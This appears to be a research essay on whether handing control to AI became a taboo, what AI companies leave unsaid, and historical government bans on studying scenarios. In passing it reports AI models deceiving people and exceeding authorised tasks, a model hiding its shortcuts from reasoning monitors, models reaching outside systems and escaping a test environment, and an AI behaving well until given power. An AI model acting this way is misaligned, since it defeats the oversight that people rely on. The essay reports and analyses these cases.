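In *Being Against Handoverism* on December 4, Mowshowitz (2026) called the Axios framing uncharitable at best, arguing that people already give AI "some decision-making power" whenever they let it write code. Mowshowitz also suspected that "top AI executives" mostly referred to a line that OpenAI often promotes, and found that Amodei's reply matched his earlier public statements. The slide came from a 2023 presentation, and Mowshowitz doubted that it had full corporate approval.

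But Mowshowitz's more serious complaint about every company was that "The Plan is No Plan." Mowshowitz argued that most AI leaders know people don't want handover, but intend to build superintelligence anyway and have no stable alternative to handover. Mowshowitz's example was a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants to keep humans in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor and contain untrustworthy ones. This would require a cap on the rate of AI progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz could find only one other plan that was neither handover nor something at least as bad, which was to not build superintelligence.

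A day later, Connor Williams said he did not believe Amodei's denial. He thought one could reasonably infer from Amodei's own writing that Amodei supported handover, and he pointed to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. One of them may be co-founder Tom Brown, who, as Parekh notes, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff".

Mowshowitz and Williams disagree less than they seem to, because Mowshowitz was judging whether Amodei had contradicted himself, while Williams was judging where Amodei's ideas lead. The statements of Amodei's colleagues are better evidence about the company than about him. But his denial is weak evidence of what he believes, because Anthropic had gone public the week before and he had good reason to reject an unpopular idea whether or not he privately found it attractive.

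### If AI decides better, does refusing cost lives?

According to Mills, supporters of handing control to AI reason from cases such as driverless cars. Once statistics show that AI drivers kill fewer people than human drivers, it makes sense for humans to drive much less. If an AI could also cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, every decision people insisted on making themselves would have victims. Refusing to hand over control would then be irrational, and perhaps unethical.

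In June, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), then a visiting scholar at Forethought, had made a fuller case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The blogger argued that AI systems could be more virtuous than people, because their makers can aim for compassion and honesty, while evolution had no such aim. They could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to handle crises that unfold too quickly for a human committee to meet. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over control only if there were strong evidence that the systems were not scheming, and if they remained willing to change their values in response to good arguments. They would also need a record of success on smaller jobs, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people made the most important decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

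*Types of handoff to AIs* adds a reason to hand control to AI even if it is not wise. Two countries in an arms race might be unable to trust each other's promises but able to trust an AI built to enforce a treaty. Handing control to that AI could then be the least bad option.

These arguments depend on comparing handing control to AI with what would otherwise happen, which is their main strength. Human governments start wars and neglect epidemics, so a critic who compares AI government with a perfect democracy is using the wrong baseline.

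### Legitimacy, consent and irreversibility

The comparison with cars leaves out what happens when the AI turns out to be bad. Suppose that a good AI government would save b lives a year, that a bad one would cost h lives a year, and that p is the chance of getting a bad one. People are considering a period of T years, and they would need r years to notice a failure and take back control. Handing over saves more lives than it costs if

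(1 − p) × b × T > p × h × r

In an invented example, h is 99 times b, and T is 50 years. If people could take back control within a year, handing it over would be worth it as long as p was below about 34%. If they could never take it back, r would equal T, and p would have to be below 1%. An AI that is far too dangerous to hand control to permanently could therefore be worth trying if people could take control back within a year.

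A manufacturer can recall a faulty self-driving car, and millions of journeys give a good estimate of how often its software fails, but nobody can run millions of trial governments. An AI that wanted power could also behave perfectly in every smaller job until it was put in charge of a government, so Bentham's Bulldog demands evidence about an AI's motives as well as its record.

A legal right to reverse the decision might not help for long. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes what people might do after a successful handover, such as advising the AI systems on subjects the systems have not mastered and commenting on proposed futures so that the systems can follow human values. One reader replied that people who only review proposals gradually lose the ability to produce them. They can judge difficult work because they once did similar work, and they may not notice their judgement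 getting worse. If so, r grows every year, even if the constitution still lets people dismiss the AI.

Legitimacy is a separate objection that would apply even if p were zero. Amodei compared handing control to AI with autocracy, where a ruler does not gain the right to make decisions by making better ones than the public. The writer Jack Despain Zhou put the objection most directly in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026): "I do not consent." Zhou also argued that perfect alignment is impossible because every person and every group is a coalition of competing wills. In Zhou's view, any single authority that permanently settled their conflicts would create permanent losers, who would be right to resist.

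Bentham's Bulldog replied that representative democracy is already a kind of handover, since voters let politicians decide for them. But voters can dismiss politicians at the next election, and they might be unable to dismiss a superintelligence. Another reply was that keeping humans in charge could disenfranchise far more beings, because there may one day be enormous numbers of conscious digital minds with no vote. That argument depends on whether such minds can exist and have interests, and while it supports giving them rights, it doesn't by itself justify taking decisions away from people.

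Bentham's Bulldog's remaining reply is that, on some plausible moral views, a system of government is good because of the quality of its decisions, not because people had a say in them. On these views, legitimacy is useful only because it tends to produce good results. Someone who rejects them could refuse to hand control to an AI even after watching it outperform every government in history. This moral disagreement is the crux, and more evidence about AI couldn't settle it, though it could settle the argument about p and r.

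### Was handover a taboo?

Several features of the debate fit Tetlock and colleagues' model of how people protect sacred values. Amodei wrote that society should never sacrifice self-determination "at the altar of efficiency", which closely matches the idea of a taboo trade-off. Moore described human control as a gift from God. Zhou wrote of "power-seeking men who think they know what's best for us". Williams refused to accept Amodei's denial, which resembles the hospital experiment, where rejecting the forbidden option did not fully restore the director's reputation.

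Supporters of handover also described it in ways that make taboo trade-offs easier to accept. Comparing it to driverless cars presents giving up political power as a routine question of safety statistics. Claiming that people would die if handover were refused presents it as a tragic choice between human control and human survival. Both arguments could be sound, but they would make handover easier to accept even if they weren't.

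Other facts fit badly with the view that handing control to AI was a taboo subject. Alexander and Bentham's Bulldog argued for it at length, and there is no sign that either lost work or friends over it. Zhou found Alexander's proposal repellent but still called Alexander a role model as a writer. Teslo wanted more people to discuss the subject, whereas someone protecting a taboo would normally want fewer. Ball despised the idea but offered evidence against it and said what would change his mind.

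The critics were also mostly objecting to a plan, and opposing a plan doesn't make its subject taboo. For the scenario to be taboo in the strict sense, people would have to suffer for *analysing* handover without recommending it, and the public record contains no clear case of this. If there was a taboo, it probably affected executives most. Mills reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed the public backlash against AI. That fear could discourage them from saying certain things in public even if nobody in the industry found the idea offensive.

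### Three other explanations

Commercial positioning could partly explain who spoke and when. Anthropic had just gone public, its competitors had an interest in making it look extreme, and Ball and Altman both work for one of those competitors. But Teslo and Zhou do not appear to have been competing with Anthropic, and Alexander's essay came out weeks before the company went public. Anthropic also had a commercial motive, since it gained from its denial just as its rivals gained from their criticism.

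Real disagreement best explains the essays. Zhou and Bentham's Bulldog understood the proposal in much the same way, but they disagreed about whether anyone could trust an AI with such power and whether good decisions are enough.

Much of the quarrel between Axios and Amodei seems to come from confusion over terms. The sources described "some decision-making power", the headline used the term "free will", and Amodei's reply was about government. Castro noted that Altman, who called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", holds a position close to Amodei's stated position.

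A survey could show how much of the disagreement is only verbal. Researchers could ask employees of AI companies and their critics whether an AI that had outperformed people for ten years should make specific decisions without human approval, such as setting a patient's insulin dose, approving the next training run, dividing a national budget or vetoing a law. If the two groups gave similar answers, their disagreement was mostly about words. If their answers differed, researchers could ask again, this time supposing that people could reverse the decision at any time. Those who changed their answer were worried about irreversibility, and those who still said no probably cared about legitimacy.

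A test for commercial positioning would compare what companies do with what their leaders say. Amodei's accusation would look stronger if a company whose executives praise human agency had automated as much of its own research as its rivals. Outsiders can't make that comparison yet. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to get regular reports on how far companies have automated AI development, which would supply the missing figures.

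A taboo would show up in how people judge a colleague who has only studied the question. Researchers could test this by adapting the hospital experiment, asking participants to judge two analysts whose manager assigned them to examine handover. Both analysts reject it, one quickly and one slowly. Participants who still thought less of the slower analyst would be objecting to the thinking itself. Ball believes there is a silent consensus, but nobody has yet measured whether there is one. The same study could ask people anonymously whether they expect handover, whether they want it, and how many of their colleagues they think would agree.

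## What do AI companies and safety researchers leave unsaid?

Ball's "silent consensus" is hard to confirm because people who keep quiet leave little evidence. The best evidence of enforced silence is a written rule or contract, and the next best is a survey. Most of the evidence from the AI field is weaker, consisting of testimony by insiders, many of them anonymous, and outsiders' inferences from patterns. On the whole, AI companies seem to restrict what staff say in public to protect the business, but they have also acted on findings that cost them money. Safety researchers hold back too, often because they think a milder message will persuade more people.

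### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, OpenAI was making departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million at risk. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to report dangers, says this was 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the policy after press coverage.

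In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details. Their silence is consistent with being bound by the agreements, but also with having little to reveal.

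The exit agreements count as documentary evidence, and commercial interest explains them best. They covered criticism on any subject, so they didn't make a particular scenario taboo. They could still keep a scenario out of public view, since former employees are well placed to say what a company chose not to examine.

Staff who raise concerns now have more protection. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. It is broader than Anthropic's policy, which covers breaches of that company's own safety rules, and it could plausibly protect someone who proposes an unpopular scenario. OpenAI counts deliberately isolating a colleague as retaliation, and it lets staff go to Congress or a regulator, such as California's attorney general, without telling the company first. But it lists leaks to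 the media as misconduct, so staff usually can't safely take a warning to a newspaper. OpenAI's compliance team can pass an escalated safety concern to a committee of the board, or close the matter by concluding that the right people have already made the decision.

The law has changed less. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, protects people who disclose a safety risk, but only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if no law has been broken. In June 2026, Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed adding nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections,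 arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

Whistleblowing rights also do little for employees who don't know they have them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative surveyed employees of the leading developers and found that most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*.

Even with a good policy, retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is true. Her former colleagues may not know either, and some may keep quiet in case she was dismissed for speaking up.

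### Findings that are bad for business

In December 2025, WIRED cited four people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. One economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after telling colleagues that the research team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work and studies where AI may cause disruption. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects but should also build solutions, because it was releasing the technology.

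This is testimony, and self-interest explains it better than a taboo does. Sam Altman has said on a popular podcast that AI will eliminate jobs, so the subject isn't forbidden at OpenAI. But a senator could quote a study with the company's name on it in a speech. Kwon's answer could also be sincere. To find out, an outsider would need to read the unpublished drafts and check whether OpenAI had required stronger evidence for gloomy findings than for cheerful ones.

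Vishal Maini, a former employee of Google DeepMind, describes something closer to a taboo. He is one of 12 current and former employees of the leading companies whose interviews were published in September 2026 by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) quotes him as recalling that when he joined DeepMind, nobody at any level was allowed to discuss human extinction with outsiders. If he remembers correctly, the ban applied to the topic itself, however good the speaker's evidence was. But it applied only to external communication, and DeepMind had safety teams, so staff could study a danger that they couldn't mention in public.

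The only evidence for the ban is one person's memory, and if the ban existed, it has lapsed. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, who works at DeepMind, says publicly that there is at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who still works there, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%.

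Some critics think companies like this kind of talk. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that executives warn about the end of civilisation to distract from the harm their products do now. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) adds that describing AI as dangerous suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps them raise money. Herbst replies that a marketing department would be unlikely to ban its most effective message. That is a fair answer for the period of the DeepMind ban, but it doesn't show what motivates executives today.

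AI executives can now profit both from alarming investors about AI's dangers and from reassuring customers. Only 26% of American voters view AI positively, according to a poll that Axios cites, and several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban it. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in April 2026, after personal attacks on industry leaders, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked the industry to tone down its rhetoric. Commercial interest can explain almost any public statement about the danger, so it is a poor guide to what the speaker believes.

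### Rehearsing for a revolt

Companies also analyse some scenarios without telling the public. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would happen if an AI catastrophe turned voters and politicians against them. They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

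The planners assume that Democrats would try to shut down AI quickly but would struggle to do so. The economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and nobody can take back models that people have already downloaded. The companies put much of their effort into educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. OpenAI told Curi that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and doesn't treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

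Most of this comes from anonymous sources, although OpenAI confirmed that it holds exercises. The scenario is unwelcome, but executives who spend meetings on it are not treating it as taboo. Keeping the exercises private also has an innocent explanation, since airlines don't advertise that they rehearse their response to a crash.

It would be more troubling if executives privately expected a catastrophe that their public assessments played down. Anthropic's "low" rating for misaligned AI covers only its own models and one kind of cause. An honest assessor could give that rating and still expect a disaster within a year, because the attack could come from a criminal using anyone's model. Readers could judge better if companies also published how likely they think a major AI disaster is from any source.

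### Acting on bad news

Several AI companies acted on unwelcome findings at their own expense in 2026, which suggests that companies don't avoid such findings as a rule. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's alignment standards. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

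Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) discloses a mistake that nobody outside the company would have noticed. A training run was supposed to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, but Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This suggests that developers who read a model's reasoning to check its behaviour can be badly misled, which is an awkward finding for Google because it relies on this check.

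Since July, Anthropic has disclosed several cases in which its models reached real outside systems during security tests. Herbst reports that in October the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September.

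These are mostly documented decisions, and honest judgement explains them fairly well. Self-interest may also have influenced them, because some of the incidents were already public and a company that ignored them could have faced lawsuits or new laws. Google's disclosure is harder to explain by self-interest.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be safely released, and some feared that executives would put profit first. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security and might hold back again "even when it costs us". The employees spoke anonymously, but they also described colleagues arguing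 about whether to train new models at all, so their anonymity doesn't show that the subject is taboo at work. OpenAI's rule against leaks is reason enough for its staff to withhold their names.

All of these decisions concern models that misbehave, a danger companies already list and test for. They are weaker evidence of how a company would treat a scenario it doesn't list, such as its own leaders misusing AI.

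OpenAI has partly addressed that subject. In August 2026, it started a blog for Ball's team, which studies how people could lose political power as AI replaces the soldiers, officials and taxpayers whom governments depend on. In the first post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) writes that no company should control the economy or the basic structure of society. The views are Ball's own, and the post deals mainly with governments. Ball also writes that no amount of scientific progress or economic growth would justify losing individual autonomy in the long run, which almost exactly matches Baron's definition of a protected value. Yet the team exists to analyse how that loss could happen. People can hold a value absolutely and still study threats to it, at least when they present the study as a defence of the value.

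### The option of slowing down

For years, people who worried about AI said little about building it more slowly. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, described this in December 2022 in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Her colleagues feared a machine that might kill everyone, but most worked on making it safe and hardly considered not building it. Some thought a slowdown would require impossible global coordination or give the lead to someone less careful. Others worried that pushing for one would antagonise AI researchers. Grace replied that people had already held back other valuable technologies, including human cloning and nuclear power.

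This account comes from someone who knew the field well. The doubts about coordination were probably honest, and rivalry between companies and countries still makes a slowdown difficult. But the wish to stay on good terms with AI researchers was self-interested, because safety researchers needed their cooperation and sometimes relied on them for jobs. Neither reason amounts to a taboo, though both could discourage people from working out whether a slowdown was feasible.

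Slowing AI development became a respectable option within a few years. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, according to Fortune (2026). A Fortune article from the day before puts the number at more than 1,300. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. In September, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down.

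The escape gave people new evidence, so many may have changed their minds. Some may have wanted a slowdown all along and spoken up once they saw how many others wanted one too, as happens when pluralistic ignorance breaks down. Nobody appears to have asked the signatories what they had privately thought a year earlier.

### Milder words for officials

In mid-2025, Nate Soares, who had just written a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of superintelligence, accused fellow advocates of cowardice. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. In reply, the official expressed more worry about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

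Soares argues that understatement backfires because listeners notice when a remedy doesn't match the supposed danger. His example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares asks why people who really expected everyone to die would propose paperwork. He thinks politicians concluded that such rules were meant to protect big companies from competition. A friend who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto fits both accounts.

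His main evidence is the book's reception. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and those in Congress who praised it privately would not do so publicly. These responses suggest that blunt warnings can persuade people, though those who agree to read a book about extinction may be unusually open to the idea. Politicians also seem to expect that agreeing publicly would harm them.

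Soares describes the dinner firsthand but is making an inference about everyone else. Some of the people he calls cowards may be less worried than he is. Others may honestly judge, rightly or wrongly, that an official will act on a modest warning and ignore an extreme one. Some of them told Soares that he was avoiding a taboo trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. At the dinner, though, embarrassment seems the most likely reason, since the guests mentioned only small dangers even after Soares had encouraged them to speak freely. Whatever the reason, an official who hears only about Iranian nuclear material will get a false picture of what the experts fear.

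One reader of the essay replied that advocates can also err in the opposite direction by treating a claim as obvious when the listener has never considered it, which may make the listener feel foolish and stop asking questions. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what the listener already believes, and said he wasn't asking anyone to feign certainty.

### Disagreements that nobody writes down

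Safety researchers also disagree more than their publications suggest. The research organisation FAR AI interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, because many of their ideas existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". Seven at least partly accepted the field's standard story, in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different.

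They also criticised their own field. Some said it relied too much on abstract theory, was too insular or had too little independent thought. Some thought it had been a mistake to support the leading AI companies, and some thought the same about calling for a pause.

The interviews show what some researchers think, but not how common those views are. The interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which would make the field look more divided than it is. Several participants criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares's organisation, but nobody from it was available for an interview. A strict taboo on dissent is still unlikely, since many participants let FAR AI quote them by name. The more likely reason for the silence is that strategic hunches are hard to turn into a paper, and some participants thought the field already spent too much time on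 them.

In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined the arguments people do make in public. They used language models to break down arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast into separate claims. They then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one to find the root disagreements, those that would remain if the two sides settled all their other differences. If people disagreed about every kind of claim equally often, the two columns below would match.

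| Kind of claim | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining root disagreements are about definitions. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Arguments about jobs follow a similar pattern, with forecasts accounting for 47.8% of the root disagreements. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, but there were too few of those arguments to be sure.

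If sacred values were driving the public argument about extinction, disagreements about good and bad should have been more common than Koçak and colleagues found. They also tried to recover values that speakers had left unstated, and two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. Honest judgement therefore explains the stated disagreement better than taboo does. But the study covers only the reasons people gave aloud, and a forecast can itself come from wishful thinking. Someone who can't bear to think that their work is dangerous won't say so on a podcast, but will say instead that progress will be gradual.

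### Are sceptics and successionists unwelcome too?

People who think the danger is exaggerated complain of pressure in the other direction. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on advanced AI to sitting through another religion's service. At policy meetings, Salvaggio writes, people who doubt the more dramatic claims first apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist that they aren't, which seems to make others take them more seriously. Salvaggio adds that anyone who presses these doubts risks being dismissed as unhelpful or political.

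Salvaggio also called AI "hopelessly stupid", which looks wrong now. About a year later, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Still, a group can be right about the technology and make its critics uncomfortable. Apologising for an opinion before giving it is a small sign of a taboo, because people don't usually apologise for a forecast. But Salvaggio's account is one person's testimony, and it describes awkwardness, not lost jobs or cancelled invitations.

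Other signs are ambiguous. Palisade, which openly agrees that AI companies are gambling with people's lives, says it is still looking for a sceptic to interview on camera. Sceptical employees may fear their colleagues' reaction, or they may distrust an advocacy group's editing. FAR AI chose to speak only to people who took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so its account of disagreement in the field left out the people who disagreed most. Their absence isn't evidence that sceptics are punished. In the discussion of his essay, Soares doubted that more than a few people who had studied the question thought the danger was small. Another participant named a researcher who had put it at around 1%, and a third participant reported meeting well-informed sceptics who went lower.

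There is also good evidence that people can openly give low estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute gave sceptical superforecasters a platform in its tournament and rewarded them for arguing well. LeCun has spent years calling the danger overstated and remains one of the most prominent scientists in AI. Sceptics may well feel out of place at a safety conference, but they can readily express their view in the wider field.

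Successionists, who would let AI replace humanity, could be penalised for saying so within AI safety if Alexander is right about how widely people there oppose them. Outside safety circles, they seem to face little penalty. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and should not fear it. Two years later he received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. A junior safety researcher who said the same might get a colder reception, but there is no survey on this and no well-documented case of someone losing a job over it.

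## Which possibilities have governments declined to study?

Governments often leave a better record than companies do of what they decline to study, because they pass laws and answer questions from committees. In 1958 the US Senate voted to withhold public money from anyone who studied an American surrender. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a forecasting market for the Middle East a day after two senators attacked it. In 2016 British ministers decided that most departments should not prepare for a vote to leave the European Union. Each time, politicians worried about what the work would imply about the government doing it. A government that has promised permanent human control of AI could worry in the same way about planning for the loss of that control.

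### The ban on surrender studies

On August 8, 1958, Thomas Phillips, a retired general who wrote for the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, reported that the Defense Department had three research agencies studying whether the United States could keep fighting after an all-out nuclear attack. He wrote that one of them was examining when it would be better to surrender.

American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004) traces the dispute through the Congressional Record. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the air force, used the article to argue that President Eisenhower had neglected the country's defences. Eisenhower was furious that anyone in the Pentagon might have commissioned such a study. Richard Russell, a Democratic senator from Georgia, then proposed an amendment to a spending bill. It barred the government from paying anyone to study or plan an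 American surrender, and it cut off the salary of any official who proposed doing so.

Russell said he knew of no nation that had won a war after entering it with a plan for surrendering. He did not object to research on other countries' surrenders, however far back it went. Styles Bridges, a Republican, wanted the government to dismiss any employee who had taken part in such studies, which he considered a Communist technique for weakening people's resistance. The amendment made surrender a taboo scenario in the strict sense, because an official could lose pay just for proposing to study it.

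Several senators disliked the amendment but saw no safe way to oppose it. John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky thought it insulted the government by suggesting that officials might be planning a surrender. Homer Capehart of Indiana compared the Senate to a man asked whether he still beats his wife. Voting against the amendment would look like a willingness to surrender, while voting for it would look like an admission that somebody had been preparing to. Time called the subject "the year's silliest issue". The Senate passed the amendment by 88 votes to 2, but some of the 88 had said openly that they wished Russell had never raised the subject, so the count overstates how many senators thought the study itself was wrong.

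Most of them also seem to have been arguing about the wrong document. They took Phillips to mean *Strategic Surrender*, a book by Paul Kecskemeti of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the air force. According to a review by Amrine (1958), 184 of the book's 258 pages are about four surrenders in the Second World War, and only 13 discuss the future. RAND said the book never considered an American surrender.

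In *More About Strategic Surrender*, Phillips replied that he had meant a different study, by an agency he had not named. The magazine that printed his reply had earlier told readers that no such study existed, but its editors now accepted that it did. A Pentagon official had also told senators that a larger study of all-out war covered the conditions under which either side might have to surrender. This evidence suggests that the government had sponsored at least part of a surrender study, although *American Diplomacy* concludes that it had sponsored none.

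Kecskemeti's book shows why the question was worth studying. He treated surrender as a bargain in which the loser gives up its remaining ability to fight and the winner avoids the last battles. Even the defeated French and Germans had something to trade. He argued that after a full-scale nuclear war, the loser might have no working army or society left to hand over. A surrender that saved anything would therefore have to come early, while the losing side could still do some damage. A government that had never thought about this would have to judge the timing while under attack.

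Nobody has shown that the ban did any harm, and *American Diplomacy* calls the law inconsequential. Eighteen years after the vote, Foster and Brewer (1976), in *And the Clocks Were Striking Thirteen*, complained that military analysts had largely ignored how to end a war on acceptable terms. A chilling effect would explain that gap, but so would analysts' greater interest in how wars start. RAND published the paper, so its analysts could still study the wider subject.

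The ban is still law. As of April 2026, the U.S. Code's *Study or Plan of Surrender; Use of Appropriations* still bars funding for surrender studies or plans and puts officials' pay at risk.

Offended patriotism was probably not the only motive. A friend of Phillips in the State Department thought that the politicians felt guilty because they had let the budget determine military spending and saw in the article where that might lead. If so, surrender was an unwelcome scenario as well as a taboo one. This is one person's guess, whereas senators themselves described the fear of looking weak during the debate.

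### A market in coups and wars

The Policy Analysis Market was a prediction market research project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative technology. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 35 cents, the traders as a group are treating the event as about 35% likely. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked on the project, explains in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that it would have covered eight countries in the Middle East, with quarterly forecasts of things like political instability, economic growth and military activity.

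The designers of DARPA's Policy Analysis Market most wanted forecasts of how events depended on each other. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) reproduces an example from the project's website, with made-up prices for the overthrow of Jordan's monarchy and the survival of the Iraqi regime after a month of war.

| | Iraqi regime survives the month | Iraqi regime does not survive | Total |
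|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy does not fall | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

To find the chance that the monarchy falls if the Iraqi regime survives, divide the price of both happening by the price of the regime surviving:

0.30 / 0.50 = 60%

If the regime does not survive, the chance is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%. An official who saw only the total of 35% would miss that Jordan's stability depended heavily on how the war in Iraq went.

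On July 28, 2003, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the project. Dorgan's speech that day, *DARPA and the Futures Market* (2003), listed examples from the project's website, including the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a biological attack on Israel. He called the scheme "unbelievably stupid", offensive and a waste of money. Wyden's objection was more clearly moral. He thought corn futures were fine, but said "terrorism and atrocity futures" were "morally over the line" (MSNBC, 2003). Fiske and Tetlock would have predicted this reaction, since the market put a price on people's deaths.

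The secretary of defense announced the cancellation the next morning. Hanson writes that in the meantime, nobody from Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true or whether it could drop the offensive parts. John Poindexter, whose office at DARPA ran the programme, resigned soon afterwards.

Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people would be able to bet on individual terrorist attacks. The team planned to forecast totals, such as Western casualties from terrorism. The Arafat contract was one of a few colourful examples shown faintly in the background of a sample screen, and Looney agrees that assassinations were not officially listed as a likely market. But the senators had taken their examples from the project's own website. Two months earlier, DARPA had also described the wider programme to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel.

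Critics also raised the practical objection that a terrorist might buy contracts on an attack and then carry it out. Looney thinks this probably wouldn't have been worthwhile, because the bets were so small and terrorists could already make far more by betting against airline shares. It was less clear whether the market would have been accurate. In an early simulation, about a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over several days, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team then tested an automated dealer that always offered a price, and found it more accurate than the alternatives.

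Looney adds a cautionary example from the stock market. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors quickly marked down the company that had made the faulty part, months before the official inquiry identified it. When Columbia was lost in 2003, they marked down the same business, which had a new owner by then, but this time they appear to have been wrong.

No one can measure what was lost when the project was cancelled, because the team never got to run its trial with 100 testers. The project might have ended anyway, since the Senate had already voted to stop funding Poindexter's office over privacy concerns about another programme. The Pentagon had given up only one forecasting method, trading, and intelligence analysts could still use others to estimate the chance of a coup in Jordan.

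### No plan for leaving the European Union

Before the referendum of June 23, 2016, the British government campaigned to stay in the European Union. The Treasury and the Bank of England prepared for turmoil in the financial markets if the country voted to leave, but ministers told other departments not to make formal plans.

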